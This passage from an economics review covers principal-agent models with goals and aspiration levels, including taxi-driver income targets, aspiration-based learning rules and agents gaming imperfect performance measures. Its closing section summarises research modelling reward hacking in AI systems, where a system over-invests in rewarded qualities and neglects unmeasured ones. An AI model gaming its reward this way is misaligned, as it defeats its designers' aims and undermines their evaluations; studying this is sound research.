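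The model is then extended to a market with many principals and both types of agent. Agents outnumber principals, but there are fewer goal-oriented agents than principals, so the principals compete for them. If all projects are worth the same, competition continues until a principal earns no more from a goal-oriented agent than from an ordinary one. The goal-oriented agent therefore receives the whole advantage, mostly through a larger bonus, because a larger bonus also increases effort while larger base pay does not.

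| Project value | Ordinary agent | Goal-oriented agent, single principal | Goal-oriented agent, competing principals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | bonus 2; effort 0.2; profit 0.4 | bonus 4, paid half the time; effort 0.3; profit 0.6 | bonus 4, paid 79% of the time; effort 0.47; profit 0.4 |
| 8 | bonus 4; effort 0.4; profit 1.6 | bonus 4; effort 0.6; profit 2.4 | bonus 6; effort 0.8; profit 1.6 |

The switch from a random bonus to a certain one comes at a project value of

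$$\hat R = 2\left(k+z-w-\sqrt{k(k+z-w)}\right),$$

which is about 5.1 in the example. Above this value, successful agents always get the bonus, which exceeds what they need to reach the threshold. Below it, the bonus is exactly enough to reach the threshold but the agent doesn't always get it. A more ambitious agent then does worse. If the threshold rises from 4 to 5 and the project is worth 4, the agent gets its bonus after 61% of successes instead of 79%, and its effort falls from 0.47 to 0.43.

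The market result depends on principals being able to tell which agents have a goal. An agent dealing with a single principal would want to hide its goal, because revealing it could lower its bonus. In the market the agent wants to reveal its goal, and someone with a business plan or a child about to start university may be able to prove it. If projects differ in value, the principals with the most valuable projects hire the goal-oriented agents.

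Macho-Stadler and colleagues also consider an agent who suffers a loss of $k$ if he falls short, such as a debtor who faces legal action unless he can repay. His incentive to work is the same, but he may be more expensive to hire, because he needs compensation for the chance of failing. Principals prefer him to an ordinary agent only if success is valuable enough.

### Goals that carry no pay

In that model the agent's goal comes from outside the job. Employers also set goals, often with no money attached. *Goal Setting in the Principal-Agent Model* (Corgnet, Gómez-Miñambres and Hernan-Gonzalez, 2016) studies how pay changes when principals can set such goals.

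In the model of Corgnet and colleagues, the agent's utility depends on how its output compares with a goal, as well as on pay. Exceeding the goal pleases the agent, but falling short by the same amount hurts more. A goal therefore makes idling unpleasant, so the principal can give the agent a smaller share of output. It also exposes the agent to disappointment, so the principal has to raise the fixed pay to get the agent to accept the contract. They show that the saving from the smaller share is larger than the extra fixed pay.

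They tested this on 110 students, 54 in sessions without goals and 56 in sessions where principals could set them. In each of six ten-minute periods, the computer paired principals and agents at random. The agent could mentally add up tables of 36 numbers or browse the Internet. A correct table produced 40 cents and a wrong one cost 20. The principal started each period with $2 and offered a fixed payment and a share of output. If the agent refused, the agent got $1.50 and the principal kept the $2. In the goal sessions, the principal could also name an output target, and everyone knew that hitting or missing it had no effect on pay.

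Principals set a goal in 84.5% of cases. Among accepted offers, agents received an average of 41.5% of output plus $1.05 in fixed pay where goals were available, and 45.1% plus $0.99 where they weren't. Despite the smaller share, agents with goals produced about 27% more. They completed 12.5 tables per period compared with 9.8, and spent 4% of their time browsing compared with 11.2%. Principals earned 17.3% more.

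The evidence on output is stronger than the evidence on pay. The gap in fixed pay was only marginally significant, and the gap in shares was not significant once rejected offers were included. The effect on output was large, at about 96 cents per period after controlling for pay and mathematical skill. But the experiment can't show why the goals worked. Agents may have enjoyed reaching them, as the model assumes, or they may have read a goal as a sign of what the principal expected and wanted to comply.

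Agents in the goal sessions produced about $4.10 per period on average, while the average goal was $3.07, so they do not look like satisficers who stopped at the goal. Output did cluster more closely around the goal than it would have otherwise, but agents still earned a share of everything they produced above it.

### Why one bonus can beat a graded scale

An agent's reference point can also be the pay it expects. As Corgnet and colleagues recount, Herweg, Müller and Weinschenk (2010) put such an agent in the hidden-action model, using Botond Kőszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory that people compare what they get with what they rationally expected to get. Herweg and colleagues found that the best contract has only two levels of pay, even if the principal can observe many levels of performance.

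Any pay scale can be treated as a series of steps, with pay rising by $b_i$ when the measured result passes cutoff $i$. Let $Q_i$ be the probability of passing cutoff $i$ if the agent works. The agent compares its actual pay with every payment it might have received. With probability $Q_i(1-Q_i)$ it misses a step that it could have reached, and it is equally likely to reach a step that it could have missed. Because losses weigh more than gains, these comparisons lower the agent's expected utility by $L\,b_i Q_i(1-Q_i)$ for each step, where $L$ measures the extra weight of losses.

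The principal has to make up for this disappointment in base pay. In return, the step contributes

$$b_i\Big[(Q_i - q_i) - L\big(Q_i(1-Q_i) - q_i(1-q_i)\big)\Big]$$

to the agent's incentive to work. Both the cost and the incentive are proportional to $b_i$. The principal therefore does best by putting the whole bonus on the cutoff that gives the most incentive for each unit of disappointment.

For example, suppose an agent that works gets a poor, fair or good result with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. If it idles, the probabilities are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Working costs the agent 1, and $L$ is 0.5. If the principal pays a bonus for any result that is at least fair, the bonus has to be 2.90 to make the agent work, and the principal pays another 0.23 to compensate for disappointment. If the principal pays a bonus only for a good result, the bonus has to be 6.25 and the compensation is 0.75.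 Any mixture of the two has a cost in between, so the principal pays the same bonus for fair and good results. If the agent only disliked risk, the principal would make three different payments, because each result gives different evidence about whether the agent worked.

The two-level result holds exactly only if the agent values money linearly apart from its feelings about gains and losses. The result may help explain why employers often pay a lump sum for meeting a quota. Unlike the goal-oriented agent, which aims for a fixed sum, this agent has a reference point that depends on the contract and on its own plans.

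### Setting a target that matches the principal's preferences

Many executives give managers a target and reward them for meeting it. A manager rewarded this way will choose the project most likely to meet the target, which may not be the one the executive would have chosen. In *Utility*, Abbas and Matheson looked for a target that removes this conflict.

They scale the principal's utility $U$ to run from 0 for the worst result to 1 for the best. Let $F(x)$ be the probability that a project returns $x$ or less. The project's *aspiration equivalent* is the target $\hat x$ for which

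$$1 - F(\hat x) = E[U].$$

The chance of beating the target equals the principal's expected utility from the project. If every project has its own target, calculated this way, an agent that picks the project most likely to beat its target also picks the one the principal likes best.

Suppose a risk-neutral principal scores returns from 0 to 100 and has two projects. Project A's return is equally likely to fall anywhere from 40 to 60, and project B's anywhere from 20 to 100.

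| | Project A | Project B |
|---|---|---|
| Principal's expected utility | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Chance of reaching a fixed target of 40 | 100% | 75% |
| Chance of reaching a fixed target of 70 | 0% | 37.5% |
| Project's own aspiration equivalent | 50 | 52 |
| Chance of reaching its aspiration equivalent | 50% | 60% |

The principal prefers B. A fixed target of 40 makes the agent choose A, because A is certain to succeed. A fixed target of 70 makes it choose B, but it would choose B even if B were much worse on average, as long as B had some chance of reaching 70. Low targets thus make an agent act as if averse to risk, and high targets make it seek risk. The project-specific targets make the agent choose B for the same reason the principal prefers it.

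Abbas and Matheson also use the method to update targets. In their example, a manager has an 85% chance of meeting a revenue target of $3 million, then discovers a better option that makes meeting it almost certain. Keeping the target would leave the manager little reason to aim higher. If the principal's attitude to risk stays the same, the new target should be $4.1 million. The manager has a 95% chance of meeting it, and both sides are better off.

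The method assumes that principal and agent agree on the probabilities, or that the principal trusts the agent's forecasts. An agent that understated every possible return from B by 20 would get a target of 48 instead of 52 and have a 65% chance of meeting it. The model also leaves out effort, so it shows how to steer a choice between projects but not how to make someone work.

Abbas and Matheson cite Simon on aspiration levels that change over time. Unlike Simon's agent, theirs examines every project before choosing, and its target changes only when someone recalculates it from a new forecast.

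### Do taxi drivers stop at a target?

The best-known evidence that workers have income targets comes from New York taxi drivers, who, unlike most workers, can choose their hours. In 1997 Colin Camerer, Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and Richard Thaler reported that drivers worked fewer hours on days when they earned more per hour. They suggested that drivers set a rough income target for the day and went home when they reached it.

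Economists measure this response by an *elasticity*, the percentage change in hours that goes with a 1% rise in hourly earnings. A driver who always stops at the same income has an elasticity of −1. A driver with no target should have a positive elasticity, since good days are the best days to work long hours. Setting a daily target is therefore an inefficient way to earn money. Camerer and his colleagues found a strongly negative elasticity.

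Farber's *Why You Can't Find a Taxi in the Rain* (2014) sets out a simple model of such a driver, based on Kőszegi and Rabin's theory. The driver's utility has a kink at the target, but no jump, because an extra dollar matters more below the target than above it. Suppose a dollar counts as 1.2 below the target and 0.8 above it. The driver expects to earn $25 an hour for eight hours, so the target is $200. If the disutility of a day's work rises with the square of the hours, the driver's best choices are as follows.

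| Actual hourly earnings | Hours with no target | Hours with a target | Day's income with a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 6.4 | 7.7 | $154 |
| $23 | 7.4 | 8.7 | $200 |
| $25 | 8.0 | 8.0 | $200 |
| $27 | 8.6 | 7.4 | $200 |
| $30 | 9.6 | 7.7 | $230 |
| $35 | 11.2 | 9.0 | $314 |

The driver stops at exactly $200 only if earnings are between about $22.80 and $27.95 an hour. Outside that range, higher earnings lead to longer hours, as they would without a target. A driver who followed Simon's rule with a fixed aspiration of $200 would stop there at any wage. In the kinked model, only a small, unexpected rise in earnings can make the driver go home early. A rise the driver expects, such as on a busy Friday, also raises the target.

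Farber had already challenged the 1997 finding. In *Is Tomorrow Another Day?*, he argued that a driver's decision to stop should depend much more on hours worked so far than on income so far, and his own sample of drivers supported this. In *Reference-Dependent Preferences and Labor Supply*, he estimated each driver's target directly. He found that drivers might have a target, but that it varied a lot from day to day and most shifts ended before the driver reached it. Such a target would do little to predict when a driver will stop.

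Crawford and Meng (2011), in *New York City Cab Drivers’ Labor Supply Revisited*, reanalysed Farber's data and reached a different conclusion. Farber had let each driver's target vary randomly from day to day, but around the same average on every day of the week. Drivers earned systematically more from Thursday to Sunday, however, and a test rejected equal incomes across the week ($p = 0.0014$). Crawford and Meng instead set each driver's income target for, say, a Tuesday at the driver's average income on previous Tuesdays. They calculated a target for hours in the same way.

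They then separated the days when a driver's early earnings were higher than expected from the days when they were lower. A driver without targets should behave about the same on both, because early luck barely affects lifetime income and, in these data, does little to predict earnings later in the day. But drivers' hours strongly affected their decision to stop on good days and their income did not, while on bad days the reverse was true. This fits drivers who have targets for both hours and income and tend to stop when they reach the second. On a good day they reach their income target early and stop at their usual hours. On a bad day they reach their usual hours first and carry on until they have made their usual income.

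This explains why Farber found no overall effect of income on stopping while Camerer and his colleagues found negative elasticities, since the effects on the two kinds of day partly cancel out when combined. It is a good explanation of a rather small dataset, though a model with two targets can fit more patterns than a model with one. Crawford and Meng estimated a single set of preferences for all drivers, but they cite work by Kirk Doran that found that some drivers have targets and others don't.

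Farber's 2014 paper used far more data, a sample from the records of every New York taxi trip from 2009 to 2013. The blog Decision Science News reports a total of about 900 million trips. Drivers generally worked longer when they could earn more, whether or not they had expected the higher earnings. Elasticities varied considerably between drivers but were rarely strongly negative. Farber later estimated that only about an eighth of the variation in earnings was a surprise, so targets of the Kőszegi–Rabin kind could have little effect on hours.

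Farber also found that fewer taxis are on the road when it rains, and his explanation is that driving in the rain is unpleasant. The popular explanation is that drivers reach their targets sooner and go home, but drivers don't earn more per hour in the rain, so they are not reaching their targets early.

The larger dataset is better evidence about how drivers behave on average. It does not rule out that some drivers have targets, and Farber's own model allows for targets that matter only when earnings are close to what the driver expected. His regressions also use average earnings per hour over a shift, though he acknowledges that earnings vary during the day and that drivers can't know them in advance. He left for later work a trip-by-trip analysis of stopping decisions, the method that both he and Crawford and Meng had used on the smaller dataset.

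Taxi drivers are a special case for contract theory because most lease a cab for a fixed fee, pay for their own fuel, and keep all their fares and tips. In principal–agent terms, the owner has sold them the business for the shift, so a driver who goes home early bears the whole cost. An employee who stops working at a target may impose that cost on an employer instead, and may have less reason to give up the habit.

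Farber found that experience reduced income targeting among drivers. New drivers with smaller labour-supply elasticities were more likely to leave the trade, and those who stayed quickly learned to work more when it paid better.

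## Agents whose aspirations move with experience

Farber's taxi drivers learned to work longer on profitable days, which an agent with a fixed threshold could not do. Simon had allowed aspirations to adjust, and later economists combined this idea with learning models that mathematical psychologists built in the 1950s, in which people repeat choices that went well.

### The learning rule

An agent that follows this kind of rule doesn't need to know the costs or probabilities of its actions. It has some probability of choosing each action, tries one, and compares the payoff $\pi_t$ with its aspiration $A_t$. If the payoff is at least as high as the aspiration, the agent becomes more likely to choose that action again. Otherwise it becomes less likely to. The aspiration then moves part of the way towards the payoff:

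$$A_{t+1} = \lambda A_t + (1-\lambda)\pi_t .$$

The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, measures how slowly the aspiration adjusts. (Engineers who train AI systems often subtract a similar running average, called a baseline, from each reward.)

Suppose the agent in the hidden-action example can only idle or work, and the bonus is 5. Idling leaves it with 5 if the project succeeds and 0 if it fails, while working leaves it with 4 or −1. After a satisfactory payoff, the probability of the chosen action rises by a fifth of its distance from 1. After an unsatisfactory payoff, it falls by a fifth of its current value. With $\lambda = 0.8$, the first periods might go as follows.

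| Period | Probability of working | Aspiration | What happens | Payoff | Satisfactory? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | works, succeeds | 4 | yes |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.60 | works, fails | −1 | no |
| 3 | 0.48 | 1.08 | idles, succeeds | 5 | yes |
| 4 | 0.38 | 1.86 | idles, fails | 0 | no |
| 5 | 0.51 | 1.49 | works, succeeds | 4 | yes |
| 6 | 0.61 | 1.99 | | | |

In period 2 the agent sensibly works but has bad luck, so it becomes less inclined to work. In period 3 it idles and gets lucky, so it becomes more inclined to idle.

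This agent never learns to work all the time, although the average payoff is 2 from working and 1 from idling. While its aspiration stays between 0 and 4, every success satisfies it and every failure disappoints it. If $p$ is the probability of working, the average change in $p$ per period is $0.2\,(0.8 - 1.2p)$, which is zero when $p$ is two-thirds. The agent ends up dividing its time in inverse proportion to how often each action fails. Idling fails twice as often as working, so the agent works twice as often as it idles.

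A smaller bonus may not change this division. At a bonus of 2, idling pays more on average than working, so a maximizing agent would idle. The learning agent's aspiration settles at around 0.27, so a success still satisfies it and a failure doesn't. If the aspiration adjusts slowly enough to stay near that level, the agent again works two-thirds of the time. The principal then expects 4.67, compared with 2 from a maximizing agent offered the same bonus.

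### Pay rises and moving aspirations

Adjustment also changes the earlier result that extra pay can reduce effort. With a fixed aspiration of 0.8, the agent that considers idling before working stopped working when the principal added a guaranteed 0.2 to its bonus of 3.5. If the aspiration instead moves towards what the agent expects to earn, then after some time at a bonus of 3.5 it reaches 1.1, the value of working. When the principal then adds the flat wage, idling is worth only 0.9, so the agent rejects it and keeps working.

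The speed of a pay rise can therefore matter as much as its size. If the principal raises the bonus from 3 to 5 in one step, idling becomes worth 1, which satisfies an agent whose aspiration is 0.8. The agent idles, its aspiration rises to 1, and it goes on idling. If the principal instead raises the bonus to 3.5 and waits for the aspiration to reach 1.1 before raising it to 5, idling is still worth less than the agent aspires to, and the agent keeps working.

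### When adjustment leads to the best action

Whether a learner eventually settles on its best action depends on how its aspiration moves.

*Naïve Reinforcement Learning With Endogenous Aspirations* (Börgers and Sarin, 2000) studies a single agent making a repeated risky choice and finds that adjusting the aspiration can help or hurt. It helps when the aspiration starts too high, because the agent would otherwise be dissatisfied with even its best action. In the example, an agent with an aspiration fixed at 6 is disappointed by every payoff and ends up working only half the time. Letting the aspiration fall raises that share to two-thirds.

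The harm comes from probability matching, in which people choose options according to how often each one pays instead of always choosing the best. Adjusting the aspiration can cause this. Suppose the agent reacts in proportion to the gap between payoff and aspiration. If the aspiration is fixed at −2, every payoff is satisfactory, but working exceeds the aspiration by 4 on average and idling by only 3, so an agent that learns in small steps will drift towards working all the time. If the aspiration instead rises to the agent's average payoff, failures fall short of it. Even an agent that always works is then pushed away from working in 40% of periods, and it settles at working about 60% of the time.

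Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, found a way of adjusting aspirations that leads to the best action. Their agent repeatedly chooses among a finite number of actions. Each action's payoffs are independent draws from a fixed distribution with a finite mean and variance, which the agent doesn't know. The agent scores each action by subtracting its current aspiration from each payoff it has received from that action and adding up the results, so an untried action scores zero. It then takes the action with the highest score.

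Their aspiration $H_t$ moves towards the best average payoff that any action has produced so far, $\bar X_t$, and not towards the latest payoff:

$$H_t = \alpha H_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\bar X_t ,$$

where $\alpha$ is between 0 and 1. Gilboa and Schmeidler call this rule realistic, and show that realism alone is not enough. Suppose idling always pays 1 and working always pays 2. An agent that starts with an aspiration of 0 and happens to idle first gives idling a positive score. Its aspiration creeps up towards 1 without passing it, so idling keeps its positive score and the agent never tries working.

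If an agent starts with an aspiration of 10, idling falls 9 points short of it and working falls 8 short, so the agent switches between them, working nine times for every eight times it idles. As the aspiration falls, the one-point difference between the actions matters more relative to the shortfalls. At an aspiration of 2.1, idling falls 1.1 short and working 0.1, and the agent would work eleven times as often as it idles. As the aspiration approaches 2, the share of time spent working approaches 100%.

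Their first theorem extends this to random payoffs. For any probability below 1, there is a starting aspiration high enough that the agent will, with at least that probability, choose the best actions almost all the time in the long run. How high it must be depends on the payoff distributions, which the agent doesn't know. The second theorem avoids this problem by having the agent occasionally set its aspiration a fixed amount above the best average payoff so far. If the agent does this infinitely often, but in a share of periods that shrinks to zero, then with probability 1 it will choose the best actions almost all the time in the long run, whatever its starting aspiration.

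The agent chooses by total scores but adjusts its aspiration by averages. Gilboa and Schmeidler note that if it used averages for both, it might never retry an action that did badly early on by chance. The theorems don't establish how long learning takes, and they assume that payoffs don't change. A principal who keeps revising the contract would break that assumption.

With a fixed contract, though, the principal eventually faces something close to a maximizing agent and loses the extra profit it earned earlier from a favourable search order. At the bonus of 3.67 that secured hard work, the agent gets 1.2 from working normally and only 0.8 from working hard, and an agent that occasionally raises its aspiration level will discover this.

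Bendor, Kumar and Siegel (2011), in *Satisficing: A 'Pretty Good' Heuristic*, found that satisficing can lead to optimal long-run behaviour in one class of problems, but leads to sensible but suboptimal behaviour in the rest. For certain repeated choices, their model also predicts how often the agent will use each action in the long run.

The three-action example can produce both kinds of result. Suppose the bonus is 6 and the aspiration stays at 1, so that only successes are satisfactory. The agent repeats an action after a success and switches to one of the other two at random after a failure. Idling, working and working hard fail with probabilities 0.8, 0.4 and 0.1, and in the long run the agent chooses them about 9%, 18% and 73% of the time. Hard work is its best action, but the agent keeps leaving it. If hard work never failed, the agent would eventually try it and never leave it.

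### When the principal learns too

These results all concern an agent facing a fixed environment. If the principal also adjusts to experience, the two can settle on behaviour that neither would choose if they met only once and maximized their payoffs.

Bendor, Mookherjee and Ray (1994), in *Aspirations, Adaptive Learning and Cooperation in Repeated Games*, studied two players who meet repeatedly and learn in this way. Neither player needs to know what the other has done, or even how payoffs depend on actions. Their aspirations stay fixed during play, but each must equal the average payoff that the player ends up getting. Bendor and colleagues defend this simplification by citing evidence that aspirations change more slowly than choices do.

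To apply this to delegation, suppose that each period the principal decides whether to pay a wage of 3 that doesn't depend on the result, and the agent decides whether to work or idle. Replacing random outcomes with their averages gives the following payoffs, with the principal's first.

| | Agent works | Agent idles |
|---|---|---|
| Principal pays | 4.2, 2 | −0.6, 3 |
| Principal doesn't pay | 7.2, −1 | 2.4, 0 |

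This game is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The principal does better by not paying and the agent does better by idling, whatever the other does, yet both prefer the top-left outcome to the bottom-right one. Two maximizers who played once would end up at the bottom right.

Suppose both are learners, with the principal's aspiration near 4.2 and the agent's near 2, and the agent idles once. The agent gets 3, which is satisfactory, so it becomes more inclined to idle. The principal gets −0.6 and becomes more inclined to withhold the wage. Before long the principal isn't paying and the agent isn't working. Both now get less than they aspire to, so the principal becomes more inclined to pay again and the agent to work again. Each is reacting only to its own payoff, though an observer might think they were punishing each other.

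Bendor and colleagues proved that cooperation of this kind is stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma even if players occasionally make random changes. A later version, *Reinforcement Behavior in Repeated Games* (1998), tests stability by making a single small change to one player's probabilities and checking whether the pair returns to its old pattern. The stable patterns in which each player always does the same thing fall into two broad types. Some are efficient, so neither player could do better without the other doing worse. In the others, a player who changed its own action would strictly lose and could not hurt the other player. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both stable in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so a pair that starts badly may remain in mutual defection.

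Under these results, effort is possible without the standard model's incentive condition, because an agent that idles eventually loses its wage. But the theorems assume that the two players' actions fully determine their payoffs. In a hidden-action problem, the project fails 40% of the time even when the agent works, and each failure may disappoint the principal. The proof therefore doesn't show that the wage arrangement would last when projects can fail by chance.

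### A bureau that learns the wrong lesson

Bad luck can mislead a learner, and so can rewards that have nothing to do with what it did. Bendor and Moe's *An Adaptive Model of Bureaucratic Politics* (1985) simulates this in a chain of delegation. A legislature of 101 members funds an agency that enforces consumer protection rules. Consumers benefit from enforcement and businesses bear its costs, and both groups reward or punish legislators.

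The actors in Bendor and Moe's model have little information. A legislator knows how he voted on the agency's budget and whether his electoral support then rose or fell. If it rose after he moved towards a larger budget, he moves further in that direction, and if it fell, he reverses. The agency knows whether it is better off than before and what share of its budget it spent on enforcement, which Bendor and Moe call its efficiency. It adjusts its efficiency by the same trial and error.

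Each player in this model compares its current position with its previous one, not with a separate aspiration level. This amounts to the adjustment rule with $\lambda = 0$, under which the aspiration equals last period's result.

Enforcement, $E$, tends towards the level at which the two interest groups spend equally on politics:

$$50 + 0.05\,(20E - 0.04E^2) = 10 + 0.2\,(0.023E^2).$$

The left side is what consumers spend and the right side is what businesses spend. They are equal at about 184. The best level for society is 150, where the extra benefit of enforcement equals its extra cost, so if the system settles, it settles about 23% too high. Whether it settles depends on the agency's first move, how fast it adapts, and legislative oversight.

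| What the agency wants | First move | Other conditions | Enforcement | Budget | Share spent on enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger budget | more efficient | | 184 | 249 | 74% |
| Larger budget | less efficient | | falls towards zero | grows without limit | falls towards zero |
| Larger budget | less efficient | agency adapts slowly | 184 | 360 | 51% |
| Larger budget and slack | more efficient | | falls towards zero | grows without limit | falls towards zero |
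| Larger budget and slack | more efficient | oversight | 184 | 371 | 50% |

Enforcement starts low in these simulations, so legislators raise the budget whatever the agency does. If the agency happened to become more efficient first, it takes the increase as a reward and becomes more efficient still. If it happened to become less efficient, it learns that waste is rewarded. Bendor and Moe call this superstitious learning. An agency that also likes slack, meaning money it can spend on something other than enforcement, becomes wasteful even if it first became more efficient.

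Legislators in the model know only whether the agency received a larger budget and then produced less, and they harass it if it did. This crude oversight is enough to stop the collapse, though the agency ends up costing about 50% more than in the first case. Slow adaptation also helps, because the budget grows faster than efficiency falls. Enforcement then passes 184, and the agency gets its first budget cut while it is still fairly productive. Taxes have a similar effect. If consumers take account of what the agency costs them, they stop supporting budget increases, and an agency that began by cutting its efficiency settles at an enforcement level of 56 with a budget of 1,485.

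Bendor and Moe set out to challenge William Niskanen's standard theory, in which a well-informed bureau gets a passive legislature to grant it a larger budget than society would want. A taste for slack brings budgets and output closer to the social optimum in Niskanen's theory, but makes the outcome much worse in Bendor and Moe's model. Much of this result depends on a very simple learning rule, in which agents always repeat what worked. Bendor and Moe acknowledge that superstitious learning would be less common if success only made an action more likely, as in the learning rule above.

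### Principals and agents without prior knowledge

Rose and Willemain (1996), in *The principal-agent problem with adaptive players*, used a computer simulation in which the principal and agent lack the knowledge that the textbook model assumes. Neither knows its own utility, the other's utility or the probabilities of different conditions, and each learns by a statistical rule. The principal may settle on a contract that is not the best for it, or never settle on one.

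Each side's expectations strongly affect the outcome. In some cases the principal can lower the agent's expectations and get more effort for less pay. Expectations and aspirations may well move together, although an expectation is a forecast and an aspiration is a standard.

For the satisficing agent that considers idling first, this tactic would help the principal only up to a point. With an aspiration of $A$, the agent finds working satisfactory once the bonus reaches $(1+A)/0.6$, and idling satisfactory once it reaches $5A$. If the aspiration falls from 0.8 to 0.6, the principal can cut the bonus from 3 to 2.67 and the agent will still work. But if it falls to 0.5 or below, any bonus large enough to make working satisfactory also makes idling satisfactory, so no bonus will make the agent work.

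### Limited information and limited memory

A group at the University of Klagenfurt keeps most of Holmström's model but removes some of what the principal and agent know. In Leitner and Wall (2021), *Micro-level dynamics in hidden action situations with limited information*, output depends on the agent's effort and on outside conditions, and the agent receives a share of it. Both sides know how effort affects output, and the principal knows the agent's preferences. Neither knows how outside conditions vary. The agent sees them after each period, but the principal has to estimate them.

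The principal assumes that the agent made the effort the contract was designed to produce, and she attributes any difference in output to outside conditions. If she expected that effort to yield 100 and output is 90, she records that conditions reduced output by 10, even if the agent made less effort. She predicts next period's conditions by averaging one, three or all of her past estimates. The agent makes its predictions the same way, but from its own accurate observations.

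The principal also has limited knowledge of what effort she could ask for. Each period she finds two alternatives at random, compares them with her current target, and designs a contract for whichever seems most profitable. She looks either close to the current target or further away. Leitner and Wall describe the wider search as more likely when she is "unsatisfied", which sounds like Simon, but the trigger is her estimate of outside conditions, not a level of profit that she wants to reach. (Taken literally, their printed formula triggers the wider search after good conditions instead of bad ones. The principal's tendency to search widely made little difference to the results.)

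Leitner and Wall ran 108 combinations of settings 700 times each. After 20 periods, average effort was between 65% and 97% of the level in the standard solution. When both sides remembered everything, effort reached about 95–97% in the calmest environment and 88–91% in the most turbulent, but it fell to 65–84% when they remembered only one period.

Effort stays below the optimum because of what Leitner and Wall call the Sisyphus effect. As the principal's target approaches the highest effort she believes she can induce, a small change in her forecast can make the target appear impossible. She then has to start again from a random point and loses the good solution she had found. A target that leaves some room for error may last longer.

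The agent sometimes works harder than the standard solution requires because it misjudges the conditions. With one period of memory in the most turbulent environment, it does so in about a fifth of periods, exceeding the required effort by around 30% on average.

*Limited intelligence and performance-based compensation* (Reinwald, Leitner and Wall, 2021) varies the principal's and the agent's memory separately. The best contract did not emerge. Principals offered the agent a smaller share of output in more turbulent environments and a larger share when they had better memories, while the agent's memory had no significant effect. With a well-informed principal and stable conditions, effort almost reached the standard level. A companion paper, *Effects of limited and heterogeneous memory in hidden-action situations* (2021), reports that the agent is worse off when the principal's memory is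 limited, but that limits on the agent's memory harm neither side.

In the Klagenfurt models, the agent chooses the effort that maximizes its expected utility each period, given its beliefs about outside conditions. It has no aspiration level. These simulations show that bounded learning by the principal can reduce effort even when the agent maximizes, so a firm can't conclude from low effort alone that its employees are satisficing.

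### How organisations adjust their aspirations

Direct evidence on aspirations has to come from goals that people or organisations record. In *Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, Mezias, Chen and Murphy (2002) studied field data from a large firm and found that aspirations depended on the previous aspiration, how performance compared with it, and how performance compared with that of others.

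The simple adjustment rule contains only the first two influences, as one can see by writing it as

$$A_{t+1} = A_t + (1-\lambda)(\pi_t - A_t).$$

Including other branches' results changes where a branch's aspiration settles. Suppose its new aspiration is 80% its old one, 10% its own latest result and 10% the average result of other branches. If the branch always earns 1 and the others earn 2, its aspiration settles at 1.5, and it is permanently dissatisfied. If it earns 2 and the others earn 1, its aspiration also settles at 1.5, but it has no reason to look for anything better.

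Like the occasional increases in aspiration in Gilboa and Schmeidler's second theorem, comparison with others can therefore make a branch that has settled for a poor method try another. But those increases become rarer over time, while comparison with more successful branches may continue indefinitely. A branch that earns less because of its location will keep finding its best method unsatisfactory and abandoning it, and may also become more willing to game the measure.

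Recorded goals are an imperfect guide to aspirations. In a firm, a manager may have imposed a goal, or a branch may have negotiated a low one to be sure of reaching it. A goal that follows past results may therefore reflect how the firm sets targets rather than what results would satisfy anyone.

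## When satisficing agents game a measure less, and when they do not

A maximizing agent games a measure whenever gaming gives it the highest payoff. A satisficing agent might not, if it has already found an honest option that is good enough.

### What a maximizing agent does with an imperfect measure

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent that divides its effort between tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. One of its examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. A bonus for scores gives teachers a reason to spend more time on the basic skills the test covers and less on encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which it doesn't measure.

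Suppose teachers don't mind risk and would put some effort into both tested and untested skills without a bonus. Let $B_1$ and $B_2$ be the value to the school of one more unit of effort on tested and untested skills, and let $d$ be the amount of untested effort that each extra unit of tested effort displaces. The best bonus per unit of tested effort is then $B_1 - dB_2$. If $B_1$ is 10, $B_2$ is 8 and $d$ is a half, the school should pay 6 rather than 10.

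The best bonus may even be zero. A homeowner can measure whether a contractor finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and in the model a job done without them is worth nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that the contractor enjoys working up to a limit and doesn't care how he divides that time. On a fixed wage, he is therefore willing to divide it as the homeowner wishes, much as the secretary in Simon's account of employment is willing to type either letter. Any bonus for finishing on time gives him a reason to neglect courtesy and detail.

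Teachers who concentrate on the test at least teach basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom also mention a South Carolina teacher who in 1989 gave her classes the answers to a state test to improve her rating. They note that they can model such manipulation as waste that the principal must weigh against the real work that incentives produce.

In George Baker's 1992 model, the agent's effort affects the performance measure and the principal's profit differently in different circumstances. A salesperson paid on revenue, for example, will work hardest when effort raises revenue most, which may not be when it raises profit most. The principal does best with weaker incentives than the standard theory recommends.

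Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI systems that developers train with a reward model, which is a second system that scores the first one's outputs. They assume that an output has many qualities, that the evaluation covers only some of them, and that the system has limited resources to divide among them. Let $w_i$ be the true value of quality $i$ to the designer, $r_i$ its weight in the reward, and $g$ the extent to which the reward, and not the designer's own aims, drives the system's behaviour. The system then acts as if quality $i$ had the weight

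$$g r_i + (1-g)w_i \ \text{ if measured,} \qquad (1-g)w_i \ \text{ if not.}$$

Dividing this weight by $w_i$ gives what Wang and Huang call the distortion index. It is lowest for the unmeasured qualities, so the system never gives them more than the ideal effort and usually gives them less. Suppose an output has two qualities worth 1 each, the reward covers one of them with a weight of 1, and $g$ is a half. If each quality equals the square root of the effort put into it, the system puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, and the designer loses about 5% of the value that an even split would give. Wang and Huang point out that designers can often calculate a reward model's weights and predict the direction of the distortion before they release a system.

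They also argue that reward hacking grows without bound as systems acquire more tools. Ten tools form 45 pairs and twenty form 190, and each pair that interacts adds something to check. An evaluation budget that grows more slowly than the number of things to check therefore covers a shrinking share of what matters. But their proof doesn't show that lower coverage always worsens distortion. If the output in the example had 100 qualities and the reward still covered one, the designer would lose only about 0.5%, because one measured quality would draw little effort away from the other 99.

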